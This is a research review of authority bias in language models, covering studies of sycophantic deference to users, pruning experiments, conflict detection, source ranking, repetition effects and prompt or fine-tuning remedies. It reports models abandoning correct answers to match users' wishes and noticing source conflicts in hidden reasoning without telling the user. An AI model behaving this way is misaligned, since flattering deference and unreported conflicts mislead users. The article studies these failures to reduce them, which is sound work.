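Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Sonnet 5, but it also rejected about three quarters of the suggestions from trustworthy sources. Its rates for the two kinds of source differed by only six points, against 20 for Sonnet 5, so it was no better at telling them apart. These averages also can't show which model used the suggestions better. Half of the suggestions were right, so a model would give the correct answer half the time whether it accepted all of them or none.

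The difference between the two models might only reflect how readily each one changes its first answer. To reduce this problem, the researchers also changed the behaviour of individual models by adding one of two instructions against sycophancy. The milder instruction was to avoid being too agreeable and to consider whether the user's claims were correct. The stronger one was to treat those claims as hypotheses and not to change an answer merely because the user objected. Both instructions mentioned only the user. In two open models, the researchers also tried activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state while it processes the prompt.

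These measures reduced the influence of both users and trustworthy sources. The correlation between the two reductions was 0.87 in the commercial models and 0.90 in the open ones, where 1 would mean a perfect straight-line relationship. Reductions this closely correlated could still differ in size. If every measure cut the user's influence by four times as much as the source's, the correlation would be 1, and the measures might be well worth using. The results do show that an instruction about users can make a model less likely to accept corrections from anyone.

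In Llama 3.1 8B, the milder instruction reduced the share of answers that changed under user influence from 57.4% to 21.8% on one set of tests, but it also reduced accuracy on MMLU, a general knowledge test, from 57.0% to 35.9%.

### Wishes are not evidence

Another result from the same study fits the updating explanation less well. In some prompts, the user expressed a wish, such as "I'd be pleased if you said B" or "I really want the answer to be B", which gives a model no reason to think that B is correct. If models changed their answers only because they treated the user's words as evidence, wishes should have had little effect.

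Qwen 2.5 7B gave way to wishes on 73.6% of the questions, compared with 51.3% for the standard set of beliefs and doubts. Llama 3.1 8B gave way to both at nearly the same rate, 57.7% for wishes and 57.4% for the standard set. The comparison is imperfect because the standard set also included challenges in a second message and doubts that named no alternative. Some of the wishes also read like requests, such as "Please let it be B", so the models may have treated them as instructions. But one would expect these results if at least some deference to users comes from a tendency to do what they want. The researchers report results for wishes only for these two open models, which date from 2024, so it would be useful to know whether the four commercial models behave the same way.

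### Removing 1,000 weights

If deference to users and updating on other sources depend on the same parts of a model, damaging one ability should also affect the other. Shapira and colleagues tested this in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B by setting 1,000 of each model's weights, about one in ten million, to zero (pruning).

To choose the weights, they collected 512 examples in which each model had abandoned a correct answer because of the user. They then estimated how much each weight contributed to these answers with a pruning score:

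S(w) = −average of ( w × ∂ℓ/∂w )

Here w is the weight's value and ℓ is the loss, which is larger when the model gives the deferential answer a lower probability. ∂ℓ/∂w is the rate at which the loss changes as the weight increases. Setting a weight to zero changes it by −w, so the score, −w multiplied by this rate, approximates the resulting change in the loss. A high score means the weight supports deference. For example, if a weight is 0.02 and the rate is −0.5, the score is 0.01, and removing the weight should make the deferential answer about 1% less likely.

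To avoid damaging the model in general, the researchers first protected the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. They then removed the 1,000 remaining weights that ranked highest on the pruning score. None of the examples they used to choose the weights contained a claim from an outside source.

On new questions from the same collections, pruning reduced the share of answers that changed under user influence from 57.4% to 37.5% in Llama and from 51.3% to 29.4% in Qwen. Removing 1,000 random weights of similar size from the same parts of the model had almost no effect. Most general abilities changed little, although Qwen's MMLU score fell from 67.9% to 64.3%. Both models could still learn the meaning of made-up labels from examples in the prompt, so they could still use at least some kinds of new information.

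But the pruned models also accepted fewer justified corrections. The table shows how much a claim shifted the log-odds of the answer it supported. A shift of 5.59 multiplies the odds by about 270, and a shift of 3.63 by about 38.

| Claim | Llama, original | Llama, pruned | Qwen, original | Qwen, pruned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User makes a false claim, model was right | 5.59 | 3.63 | 16.37 | 9.42 |
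| Reliable source makes a true claim, model was wrong | 6.14 | 2.86 | 24.86 | 18.72 |

Pruning reduced the effect of false claims from users, as intended, by 35% in Llama and 42% in Qwen. It also reduced the effect of true claims from reliable sources, by 53% in Llama and 25% in Qwen. This side effect was large in both models, and in Llama it was larger than the intended effect.

### How much the two behaviours share

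The researchers then repeated the selection with examples in which only reliable sources made claims, and compared the two sets of 1,000 weights. For a second comparison, they repeated the original selection with different random samples of examples, because even two searches for the same behaviour won't find exactly the same weights.

| Comparison with the weights for deference to users | Llama | Qwen |
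|---|---|---|
| Same behaviour, different random samples | 84.7% | 69.9% |
| Updating on reliable sources | 38.8% | 30.2% |
| Recalling facts, with no claim in the prompt | 1.0% | 0.7% |

Following users and following reliable sources had about a third of their weights in common. This is far more than the overlap with factual recall, but well below the 70% to 85% overlap between different samples of the same behaviour. If that range is the most one could expect, the two behaviours share a little under half of the weights the method can reliably identify. This suggests that they share a substantial set of weights, but that each also depends on weights the other doesn't.

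The question format might partly explain the overlap. The examples for users and for reliable sources were both multiple-choice questions with a remark about one of the options, while the factual recall questions had no options. Some of the shared weights could therefore help the model select any option the prompt mentions. A useful control would be a remark that mentions an option without supporting it, such as "Option B is the longest". The researchers protected weights that were important for ordinary multiple-choice questions, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out.

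Pruning also had no consistent effect on flattering feedback or excessive emotional support. These behaviours probably depend on other parts of the model, so preference training could encourage flattery without causing models to accept false claims, or the reverse.

The updating explanation accounts for the acceptance of false text better than for the preference for the user, which is its main limitation as an explanation of authority bias. A model that updated equally on all evidence would have no bias gap. The explanation produces a gap only if models also give the user's claims too much weight, and that assumption restates the bias without giving a cause. In the pruning experiment, the reliable sources moved both models more than the user did, though the prompts described only those sources, not the user, as reliable.

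### An experiment that could separate the explanations

Li and colleagues' prompt always gave the user label and the request to read to the same passage, so its results can't separate their effects. A better experiment would use the same two passages throughout and vary four things independently:

- which passage has the user label and which has the database label
- which passage comes first
- which passage the model is asked to read
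- whether the question comes before or after both passages

The user label, the request, the order of the passages and the position of the question each have two settings, which makes 16 prompts for each pair of passages. The effect of the user label is the difference between the average result when a passage has that label and the average when it doesn't, with everything else balanced. The effects of the request and the order are calculated the same way. Moving the question separates the effect of order from the effect of nearness to the question, because the second passage is nearer when the question comes last and the first passage is nearer when the question comes first.

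Suppose a model has a bias gap of 14 points when the request to read is attached to the user's passage. If the gap stays at 14 after the request moves to the retrieved passage, the request has no effect. If it becomes −14, the request explains the whole gap. If it becomes zero and the effects are additive, the request and the remaining causes contribute seven points each.

As in Schuster and colleagues' study, the passages should describe invented facts, and the experiment should include a baseline without source labels. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) compares three conditions, with no user message, a neutral one and a biased one, to separate the effect of adding a message from the effect of its content. A test of authority bias needs the same control, and its neutral message could be a user paragraph of the same length that doesn't answer the question.

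Models may favour the user's text because it comes from a human. To test this, researchers could attribute the user's passage to another program in some prompts and the database passage to a named human in others. If the explanation is correct, models should favour whichever passage is attributed to a human.

To test whether preference training makes models favour the user's text, researchers would have to run the same prompts on one model before post-training, after instruction training and after preference training. Changing the prompts can't test this. If the user label had an effect only after preference training, that training would be the likely cause. If the effect already appeared after instruction training, the habit of working from pasted text would be a better explanation. Models that haven't had post-training often don't follow instructions about the form of an answer, so comparing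 the probabilities they give to the two answers would be fairer than grading what they write.

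## Whether models can notice a conflict and judge which passage to trust

To handle two conflicting passages well, a model has to notice that they disagree, judge which is more credible, and answer from that one. A failure at any of these steps can produce the same wrong answer, but each needs a different fix. A model that overlooks contradictions may only need a prompt to look for them, while one that notices them but trusts the wrong passage needs a better basis for choosing. A correct answer doesn't prove that a model has all three abilities, since it may be repeating what it learned in training.

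### Choosing the credible passage

Li and colleagues tested judging and answering separately to find out why step-by-step prompting had not removed authority bias. They used five of their six models, omitting ChatGPT-3.5. In the credibility task, a model read a true passage and a false one and named the more credible. One version of the prompt said which passage came from the database and which from the user, and the other called them Passage 1 and Passage 2. In the answering task, the model answered the question from the true passage alone. The table gives the percentage of correct responses.

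| Model | Credible passage, sources named | Credible passage, sources not named | Answer from the true passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | 56.3 | 52.3 | 91.2 |
| Llama 2 7B | 48.7 | 54.6 | 89.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 53.9 | 54.2 | 93.9 |
| Mistral | 57.5 | 73.8 | 91.6 |
| Vicuna | 59.0 | 49.5 | 87.8 |

Only Mistral scored much above the 50% expected from guessing in the credibility task, and it did so in the version without source names. All five models could usually find the answer once they had the right passage.

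Naming the sources lowered Mistral's score by 16.3 points and raised Vicuna's by 9.5. The paper gives no sample size, but with 1,000 pairs per version, chance would rarely shift a score by more than about four points. Mistral's fall is what one would expect from authority bias. Mistral had apparently been using some clue to identify the false passage, and the source names made it rely less on that clue. Vicuna's rise is harder to explain, because source names don't help identify the true passage if each source is right equally often. The prompts also differed in other ways. For instance, the one with source names included two sample answers, which may have helped Vicuna respond properly.

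These scores don't show which source the models favoured. If the user was right in half the pairs, a model that always chose the user would score 50%, the same as a model that guessed.

The low scores are also hard to reconcile with the same models' answers in the order experiment. Gemma answered correctly in about 82% of conflicts and Mistral in about 89%, averaged over cases where the user's passage was false and cases where the retrieved passage was false. If the models could not tell the true passage from the false one, they would have been right only about half the time.

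The likely reason is that the credibility prompts, as printed, contain no question. The two passages agree on nearly everything, so the model has to find the one detail that differs with no indication of what it is. A question about how many pupils a school has would direct it to the number. The results support the conclusion that these models often gave the true answer but could rarely identify which passage deserved more trust. This is narrower than Li and colleagues' conclusion that language models inherently lack the ability to recognise the altered text.

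### Noticing a contradiction

The credibility task doesn't test whether a model notices a conflict, because the model is already told to choose between two passages. Park and Lee (2024) tested noticing earlier, in *Toward Robust RALMs* (retrieval-augmented language models). They retrieved five Wikipedia passages for each question and inserted a machine-written passage that supported a similar but wrong answer. They instructed the model to check the passages for contradictions and reply "conflict" if it found one. Across eight models and four sets of questions, the share of inserted conflicts that a model reported ranged from 0.14% to 52.42%.

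The researchers then used an ordinary prompt that didn't mention conflicts. For each model, they took the questions it had answered correctly from the original five passages, added the conflicting passage, and checked whether the answer changed. These are the results for some of the models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions.

| Model | Conflicts reported when told to look | Right answers kept | Right answers replaced by the false one |
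|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 32.0% | 63.1% | 28.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 30.1% | 79.7% | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.0% | 82.1% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 1.5 72B | 3.5% | 90.5% | 7.1% |

Qwen reported almost no conflicts but kept nine in ten of its correct answers, while Gemma reported far more and lost over a third. A low rate of reported conflicts therefore didn't mean a model would adopt the false passage's answer. It may not even mean the model missed the contradiction, since reporting one required replying "conflict" instead of answering. A model given one odd passage among several good ones could reasonably have answered anyway.

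These models date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones do much better when a prompt asks about each passage directly. Naphade had four later models state whether each document supported "yes" or "no" on a contested question. The models recognised that the documents disagreed at least 89.8% of the time, and classified individual documents correctly at least 76.2% of the time. Because the tasks differ, it is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the newer models and how much from the easier request.

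The effect of the request is clearer in a study of tax calculations. In *Solving versus Verifying*, Sadowski and Chudziak (2026) added contradictory facts to short cases, such as one stating both that Alice and Bob file their taxes jointly and that they file separately. The models could return an amount or decline to answer. The four that calculated well on ordinary cases, including GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, declined in at most 15% of the contradictory ones. In 63% to 76%, they returned the answer to the case as it was before the contradiction was added.

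The same four models flagged 75% to 83% of the same contradictions when asked to check the facts instead of calculating the tax. Some of this gain may come from the checking prompt, which cued the models to look for contradictions by listing "contradiction" as a possible reply. When Sadowski and Chudziak used the check to block answers, accuracy on the ordinary cases fell by at most 5.1 percentage points in any of the six models they tested, so the models weren't just flagging everything.

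*Silent Arbitration* (2026) found a similar difference with conflicting instructions. Models acknowledged the incompatibility in 72% of responses when asked about it, but in only 22% when doing the task. In another 36% of the task responses, they mentioned some tension without stating that the instructions were incompatible. Training also seems to matter. In *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026), five open models trained to follow instructions never noticed on their own that a set of logical premises was inconsistent. Models trained to reason at length did better but were still unreliable.

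Some models also notice a conflict but don't mention it in the answer. In the multiple-choice tests by Luo and colleagues, Gemini and two open models mentioned the conflict considerably more often in their reasoning, the working text before an answer, than in the explanation they gave the user. Many chat interfaces hide the reasoning by default, so the user would not see the warning. Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned the conflict more often in its explanation than in its reasoning.

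Luo and colleagues distinguish "silent adoption", in which a model follows the wrong document without flagging a conflict, from "flagged adoption", in which it flags the conflict but follows the document anyway. Silent adoption was more common. Flagged adoption occurred mostly in Gemini and Qwen, and in those cases the model noticed the conflict but misjudged which source to trust. In all five models, responses that flagged the conflict were much more likely to keep the right answer. Flagging itself may not be why, because an implausible document is easier both to flag and to reject. The results for psychology questions fit this explanation, since their false documents misled the models most often and were flagged least often.

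None of these newer experiments tested conflicts between a user's passage and a retrieved one. They do suggest that current models can detect many contradictions but often don't check for them, or don't report them, unless prompted to.

A RAG system can also use a separate component to detect conflicts. *ConflictRAG* (2026) uses a small classifier to compare passages two at a time and sends uncertain pairs to a language model. Together, they classified 90.8% of pairs correctly. However, five retrieved passages make ten pairs, and if errors were independent, the system would classify all ten correctly only 38% of the time (0.908¹⁰). Comparing a user passage with each of five retrieved passages takes five pairs, and the system would classify all five correctly 62% of the time.

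### How models rank sources

Once a model has noticed a conflict, it needs some reason to prefer one side. The source of a passage is one possible reason, and the study of source prestige by Schuster and colleagues isolates its effect. It used 7,440 pairs of tables that disagreed on one fictional detail, such as an invented person's date of birth. The source preference (SP) of each of the 13 open models is

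SP = P(A | tables with sources) − P(A | tables without sources)

P(A) is the probability the model gives to table A's answer, scaled so that P(A) and P(B) add up to one. If naming a government agency as the source of table A and a social media user as the source of table B raises P(A) from 55% to 70%, the preference for the agency is 15 percentage points. The researchers average this difference over all pairs, with the tables in both orders.

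Overall, models preferred governments to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals, whether named people or social media users. If a model preferred source X to Y and Y to Z, it also preferred X to Z. Models also favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and social media accounts with more followers. To check that the models weren't just reacting to a big number, the researchers relabelled the circulation figure as an article ID, and the preference disappeared. Academic titles, age and gender had only weak effects.

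Real publishers seem to matter in a similar way. *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) found that models, particularly large ones, had strong preferences among real-world sources, and that these preferences were similar across models.

The ranking shows that models can use a source's name consistently, but not whether they use it well, because both versions of a fictional birthday are equally true. Schuster and colleagues similarly write that no single ranking of sources is right in every context.

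### A named person and the user

Models ranked individuals below institutions, yet they favour the user over a database. These findings may be compatible, because the individuals in the ranking study, such as the invented Matthew Chen, took no part in the conversation, while the user in ABDD asked the question and asked the model to read the passage. Either action could make the passage more influential without making its author seem better informed. A habit of working from pasted text, one of the possible causes of authority bias, would have this effect.

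To connect their work with Li and colleagues' finding, Schuster and colleagues labelled one table "User" and the other "AI Assistant". Smaller models tended to favour the assistant's table and larger models the user's, except that the Gemma models favoured the user's at every size. This is weak evidence about authority bias, because the test compared the user with an AI assistant rather than a database, and labelling a table "User" doesn't make it part of the user's own message.

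A better test would put a paragraph by Matthew Chen among the retrieved passages, and then put the same paragraph in a message from a user who introduces himself as Matthew Chen. If models give an author more weight for taking part in the conversation, the paragraph should influence their answers more when it appears in the user's message, even though its author is the same.

### Stated and actual preferences

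When asked which source they trust, models often give answers that don't match their behaviour, so this simpler way of studying their judgement is unreliable. Schuster and colleagues asked models questions such as "Who would you rate higher in terms of credibility?" without showing them any conflicting facts. They compared the answers with the models' actual choices for 15 kinds of source contrast in each of 13 models, a total of 195 cases.

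In 139 cases, the stated preference matched the actual one in direction but was significantly stronger. In 38 cases, about a fifth, the model clearly preferred one source in practice and the other when asked. Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.1 70B, for example, favoured facts from younger people over those from older people, but rated older people as more credible. The models also agreed with one another more in their stated preferences than in their actual ones, perhaps because their training texts contain similar opinions about who deserves trust.

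Naphade found a related problem with individual documents. He asked Llama 3.1 70B which document's removal would change its answer most, then removed each one in turn to check. The model was right on 26% of 200 questions. With about nine documents per question, guessing would be right roughly 11% of the time, so the model identified the most influential document more often than chance, but not reliably.

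Li and colleagues' credibility task also asked models to state a judgement. Given these results, a model that can't say which passage is more credible may still respond to differences in credibility when it answers.

### Repetition and independent evidence

Agreement between independent sources is another good reason to believe a claim. If each independent report doubled the odds that an answer was right, five reports would multiply them by 32, while five copies of one report would only double them. A model should therefore count independent sources and ignore repetition.

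The 13 models did nearly the reverse. Schuster and colleagues set a government agency, the highest-ranked source, against social media accounts, which ranked among the lowest, and presented the accounts' claim in three ways. The table shows how far each presentation shifted the models' average preference from the baseline, in which each side had one table and one source.

| Presentation of the social media claim | Average shift in preference |
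|---|---|
| Two identical tables from two accounts | 33.9 points |
| Two identical tables from one account | 30.0 points |
| One table that names both accounts | 6.2 points |

One table naming two accounts had less than a fifth of the effect of two tables naming one account each, although the support is the same, and the models still preferred the government. When one account posted its table twice, which adds no support, all the models preferred the repeated claim. Repeating the same text could therefore account for nearly 90% of the apparent effect of a majority. Repetition even led most models to favour a table with no source over one with a named source.

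Software can easily remove exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to catch. Naphade studied paraphrases in GroupQA, a collection of 1,635 contested questions with 15,058 web documents. He gave each of four models up to ten documents that all opposed its original answer, using either different web pages or paraphrases of a single page. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
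|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

In all four models, paraphrases eventually changed more answers than different pages did. With only one or two documents, different pages changed Llama's answer more often, but paraphrases overtook them as the number of documents grew. When an answer did change, it took an average of 1.3 to 1.5 different pages or 1.7 to 2.2 paraphrases, depending on the model.

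Repetition may be only part of the explanation. GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, while the different documents were ordinary web text. *Blinded by Generated Contexts* found that models prefer machine-written passages. Many of the web extracts were also poor evidence. One supposed argument against the economic benefits of diamond mining is only a citation of a journal article. A control with machine-written versions of the different documents would remove the difference in style.

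The effect was weaker when the prompt already contained one document for each side. Models then needed more evidence to change their answers, and additional paraphrases soon made little difference. In these prompts, different documents influenced Llama 3.1 70B more than paraphrases did, but paraphrases still had more influence in some tests of the smaller models.

Neither study included a user-supplied passage, but repetition could easily affect a conflict between a user's text and retrieved text. If a user pastes in a false paragraph from a web page and the retriever returns the same page, the false claim appears twice. If the retriever returns several passages with the right answer, repetition may make the model less likely to trust the user's passage. ABDD has one passage on each side, so its results can't be used to measure how strong authority bias is in either situation.

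### Training a model to ignore repetition

Schuster and colleagues first instructed the models to assess the credibility of the sources and not to let "simple repetition" influence their choice. This reduced the effect, but only the largest Llama model kept the ranking it had without repetition. They then trained Gemma 3 4B, one of the smallest models in the study, to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice.

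The method uses two copies of the model. The teacher stays as it was, while the student receives a small set of additional weights that training can adjust. The teacher sees each conflict without repetition. The student sees it both without repetition and with one of the tables repeated, and training reduces the loss

L = 0.2 × D(teacher ‖ student without repetition) + 0.8 × D(teacher ‖ student with repetition)

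D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they match. Suppose the teacher gives answer A a probability of 70%, and repeating the other table makes the student give it only 40%. D is then 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.4) + 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.6), or about 0.18. If training brings the student back to 65%, D falls to about 0.006. The part of the loss without repetition preserves the student's original preferences, and the researchers used that part alone for the last 200 training steps.

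The training set had 1,500 examples, with newspapers and named people as sources. The test set covered other entities and used governments and social media accounts as sources. The trained model was also instructed to consider the credibility of the sources.

| Conflict | Effect of repetition before | Effect of repetition after | Preference for government before | Preference for government after |
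|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government against no source | 45.9 | 9.55 | 29.6 | 21.5 |
| Government against social media | 33.2 | 7.2 | 3.4 | 9.1 |

Averaged over seven training runs, the effect of repetition fell by 79.2% in conflicts with an unsourced table and by 78.3% in conflicts with social media. The reduction held for kinds of source that the model hadn't seen in training, so the model had learned more than a rule about newspapers.

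But the repeated tables were exact copies, which a system could delete before the model saw them. The researchers acknowledge this and didn't test paraphrases, where training would be more useful. The method also teaches the student to reproduce the teacher's preferences, sensible or not. If a model already favoured the user's passage too much, this training would preserve the bias.

### Which ability fails

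Judging is the weakest of the three abilities. Gemma chose the credible passage 56.3% of the time when the sources were named, and answered correctly from the true passage 91.2% of the time. If it had to choose a passage and then answer from it, and a wrong choice always led to a wrong answer, it would be right in about 51% of conflicts. Perfect judging would raise this to 91%, compared with 56% for perfect answering.

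Noticing a conflict is a lesser problem in newer models, since they find many contradictions when asked directly that they would otherwise miss. Judging which passage to trust is harder to improve. Newer models rank sources consistently, but repetition can override the ranking, and the ranking does not help when the passages have no named source. No study described here shows a current model reliably picking the true passage from two plausible ones without named sources.

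Choosing between conflicting passages is hard partly because the passages themselves may not show which is right. If two unsourced passages differ only in a number, even a careful human reader who didn't know the subject could only guess which number is correct. The model needs other evidence, either from its training or from another search.

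## Whether prompts and fine-tuning reduce the bias

The simplest remedies for authority bias change the prompt or train the model further. They add no outside evidence, so they can improve the answers only if the model already has some way to tell which passage is true. Li and colleagues first tried one of each. Fine-tuning reduced the bias for two of the three kinds of replacement, but not enough for the most plausible kind. Step-by-step prompting reduced errors from false user passages but increased errors from false retrieved ones.

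### Fine-tuning on 900 examples

Ordinary fine-tuning adjusts all of a model's weights, which is expensive. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) leaves the original weights alone and trains a small set of added ones. Where the original model uses a table of weights W, the adapted model uses

W + B × A

B is a tall, narrow table and A is a short, wide one. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If B has eight columns and A has eight rows, together they contain 65,536 weights, about 0.4% as many.

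Li and colleagues trained LoRA weights for Llama 2 7B on about 900 examples from ABDD and tested the model on other examples. The bias fell in the alias and typeswap sets, but too much of it remained in the corpus set, where the false answer has the same type as the true one. The paper shows these results only in a chart. Li and colleagues conclude that LoRA may not work when the false passages are highly misleading.

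The trial used only 900 examples, about 1% of ABDD. If they had the same mix as the whole dataset, only about 200 were corpus replacements, but the paper gives neither the mix nor the size of the added tables. A larger or more balanced training set might have worked better.

More training examples wouldn't necessarily teach the model to recognise a false passage. A plausible wrong number doesn't stand out in the text the way a typeswap often does. If the user is wrong in half of the training examples, the model can learn to stop favouring the user, which removes the gap without making the answers more accurate.

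Only the false passages in ABDD are machine-written, so a fine-tuned model could also learn to reject text because of its machine-written style. It would then do well on the test examples, but this would not help against a false paragraph written by a person.

### Choosing a source before answering

The second remedy was a chain-of-thought prompt, which told the model to think step by step, decide whether the evidence under CONTEXT or QUERY was more credible, and then answer the question. Li and colleagues intended the model to answer only from the source it had chosen.

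They attribute the poor result to the first step because the models scored low on the separate credibility task. However, the step-by-step prompt included the question, which the credibility task did not.

One error rate fell and the other rose, as would happen if the prompt made the model follow the database more often and the user less often, without making it better at telling which was right. In the order experiment, according to the simple model used earlier, Llama 2 7B left 32% of conflicts unresolved and followed the user in about 75% of those. As an illustration, suppose a new prompt lowers that 75% to 60% and changes nothing else.

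| | Before | After the invented change |
|---|---|---|
| Errors with a false user passage | 24.1% | 19.2% |
| Errors with a false retrieved passage | 7.9% | 12.8% |
| Bias gap | 16.2 points | 6.4 points |
| Average error | 16.0% | 16.0% |
| Errors if the user is wrong in 90% of conflicts | 22.5% | 18.6% |
| Errors if the user is wrong in 10% of conflicts | 9.5% | 13.4% |

The gap between the two error rates falls by 60%, but their average stays the same. The change helps a system whose users are usually wrong and harms one whose database is usually wrong. To make answers more reliable in general, a remedy has to lower the sum of the two error rates. Li and colleagues do not report values for the step-by-step test, so it is unclear whether the sum rose or fell.

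Step-by-step prompting has also done poorly against sycophancy. *Sycophancy Mitigation Through Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty-Aware Adaptive Reasoning Trajectories* (2025) found that unguided reasoning often made it worse, with performance falling by up to 6.4%. The paper attributes this to the extra steps exposing the model to more of the user's input without giving it a way to evaluate its own reasoning.

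### Telling the model that a passage may be wrong

A more specific prompt can help. *Does RAG Know When Retrieval Is Wrong?* (Chen, Qian and colleagues, 2026) studies context compliance, in which a model follows a retrieved passage that contradicts its parametric knowledge. The researchers took 2,250 questions and claims from three existing collections and had Gemini 2.5 Flash alter the accompanying passages by swapping an entity, shifting a date, or adding a logical contradiction or distracting evidence.

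They then compared several prompts. The ordinary one asked for an answer based on the context. The conflict-aware one told the model to use the passage if it agreed with well-established facts, and otherwise to prioritise the more reliable information. The longest had five steps:

1. Extract the answer that the passage implies.
2. State the answer from the model's own knowledge.
3. Check whether the two answers conflict.
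4. If they do, find the statements responsible and check them against established history or science.
5. Give the most reliable answer.

Another five-step prompt, used as a control for length, instructed the model to restate the question and the passage, list the names in them, identify the type of question, and answer from the context. The results are for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Prompt | Accuracy with altered passages |
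|---|---|
| Question without a passage | 44.7% |
| Ordinary prompt | 63.0% |
| Plain step-by-step prompt | 63.7% |
| Conflict-aware prompt | 73.5% |
| Five-step conflict prompt | 78.1% |
| Length-matched control | 40.1% |

The short conflict-aware instruction produced most of the gain. Results improved most for swapped entities, the kind of change most like ABDD's corpus set, rising from 58.4% with the ordinary prompt to 79.3% with the conflict-aware one and 88.0% with the five steps. For shifted dates and distracting evidence, no prompt was clearly better than the ordinary one.

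The control shows that extra steps alone don't explain the gain. Its very low score may partly reflect answers in the wrong format. Having the model restate the false passage may also have lowered the score, since repeating a claim was enough to make models favour it in tests by Schuster and colleagues.

The five-step prompt reduced accuracy on unaltered passages from 84.9% with the ordinary prompt to 67.2%. Because it gains 15.1 points on altered passages and loses 17.7 on unaltered ones, it improves overall accuracy only if more than about 54% of passages are false, and a database with that many errors would be of little use. The paper does not report how the shorter prompt affects accuracy on unaltered passages, so its overall value is unknown.

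Some of the scores are hard to interpret. Gemini scored higher with an altered passage than with none, probably because many of these passages still contained other evidence for the right answer. With the five steps, it even scored higher on altered passages than on correct ones. Gemini had written the alterations itself, which may have made them unusually easy for it to recognise, and the scoring may have credited partial or hedged answers.

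The improvement was much smaller in the three Claude models, all of which have newer successors.

| Model | Ordinary prompt | Plain step-by-step prompt | Five-step conflict prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.0% | 73.6% | 81.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 76.0% | 73.2% | 80.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 79.4% | 75.4% | 82.0% |

The five steps may also work differently in these models. Inserting the sentence "I will trust the context completely, no conflict exists" into Gemini's reasoning lowered its accuracy from 78.1% to 28.0%, but barely affected the Claude models, so their small gains may not depend on the written reasoning.

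The study tested conflicts between retrieved text and parametric knowledge and never included a user passage, so its results apply to authority bias only by inference. An instruction to check every passage against established facts should lower both error rates when the model has learned the answer, because it helps whichever passage is false. It can't help with a company's internal figures or anything else the model never learned.

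The conflict-aware prompt might increase authority bias if a designer copied it unchanged. It warns only about the retrieved context, so a model that also had a user passage could respond by relying less on that context and more on the user's text. A prompt meant to reduce authority bias should apply the same check to both.

### Training with credibility labels

Another approach is to tell the model how much to trust each passage. In *Not All Contexts Are Equal*, Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained Llama 2 and Mistral 7B models to use labels of high, medium or low credibility, a method they call credibility-aware generation. These models are now old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest.

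The training set contained about 15,000 examples. A retriever scored how well each document or sentence matched the question, and the score determined its credibility label. GPT-3.5 then received the question, the labelled text and the correct answer, and wrote an explanation that took the labels into account. The models were then trained on these explanations. The "high credibility" label in training therefore reflected a text's relevance to the question rather than its accuracy.

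For the tests, the label could also depend on the age and source of a document:

Adjusted relevance = max( R − floor(T / threshold), 1 )

Credibility = min( adjusted relevance, S )

R is relevance and S is the reliability of the source, both from 1 (low) to 3 (high). T is the time between the document's publication and the question, and "floor" means rounding down. If the threshold is two weeks, a highly relevant article that is five weeks old loses two levels and gets a low label, however reliable its publisher is.

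One test had 480 multiple-choice questions about the news. With three fake articles for every real one, Mistral 7B answered 20.4% correctly without labels rating the reliability of each source, which is below the 25% expected from guessing. Adding the labels raised this to 31.5%, and training the model to use them raised it to 61.3%. But the researchers rated the fake articles' sources as unreliable because they had produced the articles themselves, and an ordinary system couldn't assign ratings this way.

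The trained Llama 2 7B model performed much better when the credibility labels were more accurate. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, it scored 34.0% with labels from the retriever and 62.6% when the researchers gave the high-credibility label only to documents that supported the answer. Pan and colleagues describe label accuracy as a main limitation of their method.

An ordinary system could base its labels on web domains. *AuthorityBench* has authority scores for about 10,000 of them. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) combines a manual list of about 150 domains, published ratings for about 6,100, and general rules for government and university addresses. It labels all other domains "unknown". One of the paper's prompts also includes a warning that a high-trust source can be wrong and a low-trust source can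 be right.

None of this provides a credibility label for the user's text. Credibility-aware generation labels only the retrieved documents. A pasted paragraph often comes without a web address, and if the user gives one, the system still has to check that the page contains those words. The wording is a poor substitute for a known source. In AuthorityBench, giving models the text of web pages generally made them worse at judging the pages' authority.

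A designer could label all user text "low", which would amount to a fixed preference for the database. This could close the bias gap as the invented example did, but it would be a mistake whenever users wrote about their own address or travel plans.

### Later training methods

Newer fine-tuning methods do better than those that only shift trust from one source to another. Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Parameters vs. Context*, trained Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B with LoRA to handle conflicts between retrieved text and parametric knowledge. To prepare the training data, they had the model propose answers while a stronger model criticised them and a third decided when to end the debate. They kept the right and wrong answers and recorded whether the passages, the model's knowledge or both supported the right one.

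Training then made the right answers more likely and penalised the wrong ones. The penalty for each word or word fragment in a wrong answer is approximately −ln(1 − p), where p is the probability the model gives that word or fragment. This is about 2.3 when p is 90% and 0.1 when p is 10%, so training penalises most heavily the mistakes the model is most likely to make. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers, with single-step questions in the first two columns.

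| Model and method | True passages | False passages | Passages that contradict each other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, question only | 31.7 | 32.3 | 29.7 |
| Qwen, ordinary RAG prompt | 74.4 | 11.3 | 59.5 |
| Qwen, plain fine-tuning | 74.7 | 22.0 | 68.5 |
| Qwen, training from debates | 86.9 | 37.5 | 90.6 |
| Llama, question only | 39.9 | 42.7 | 32.1 |
| Llama, ordinary RAG prompt | 76.4 | 24.9 | 61.2 |
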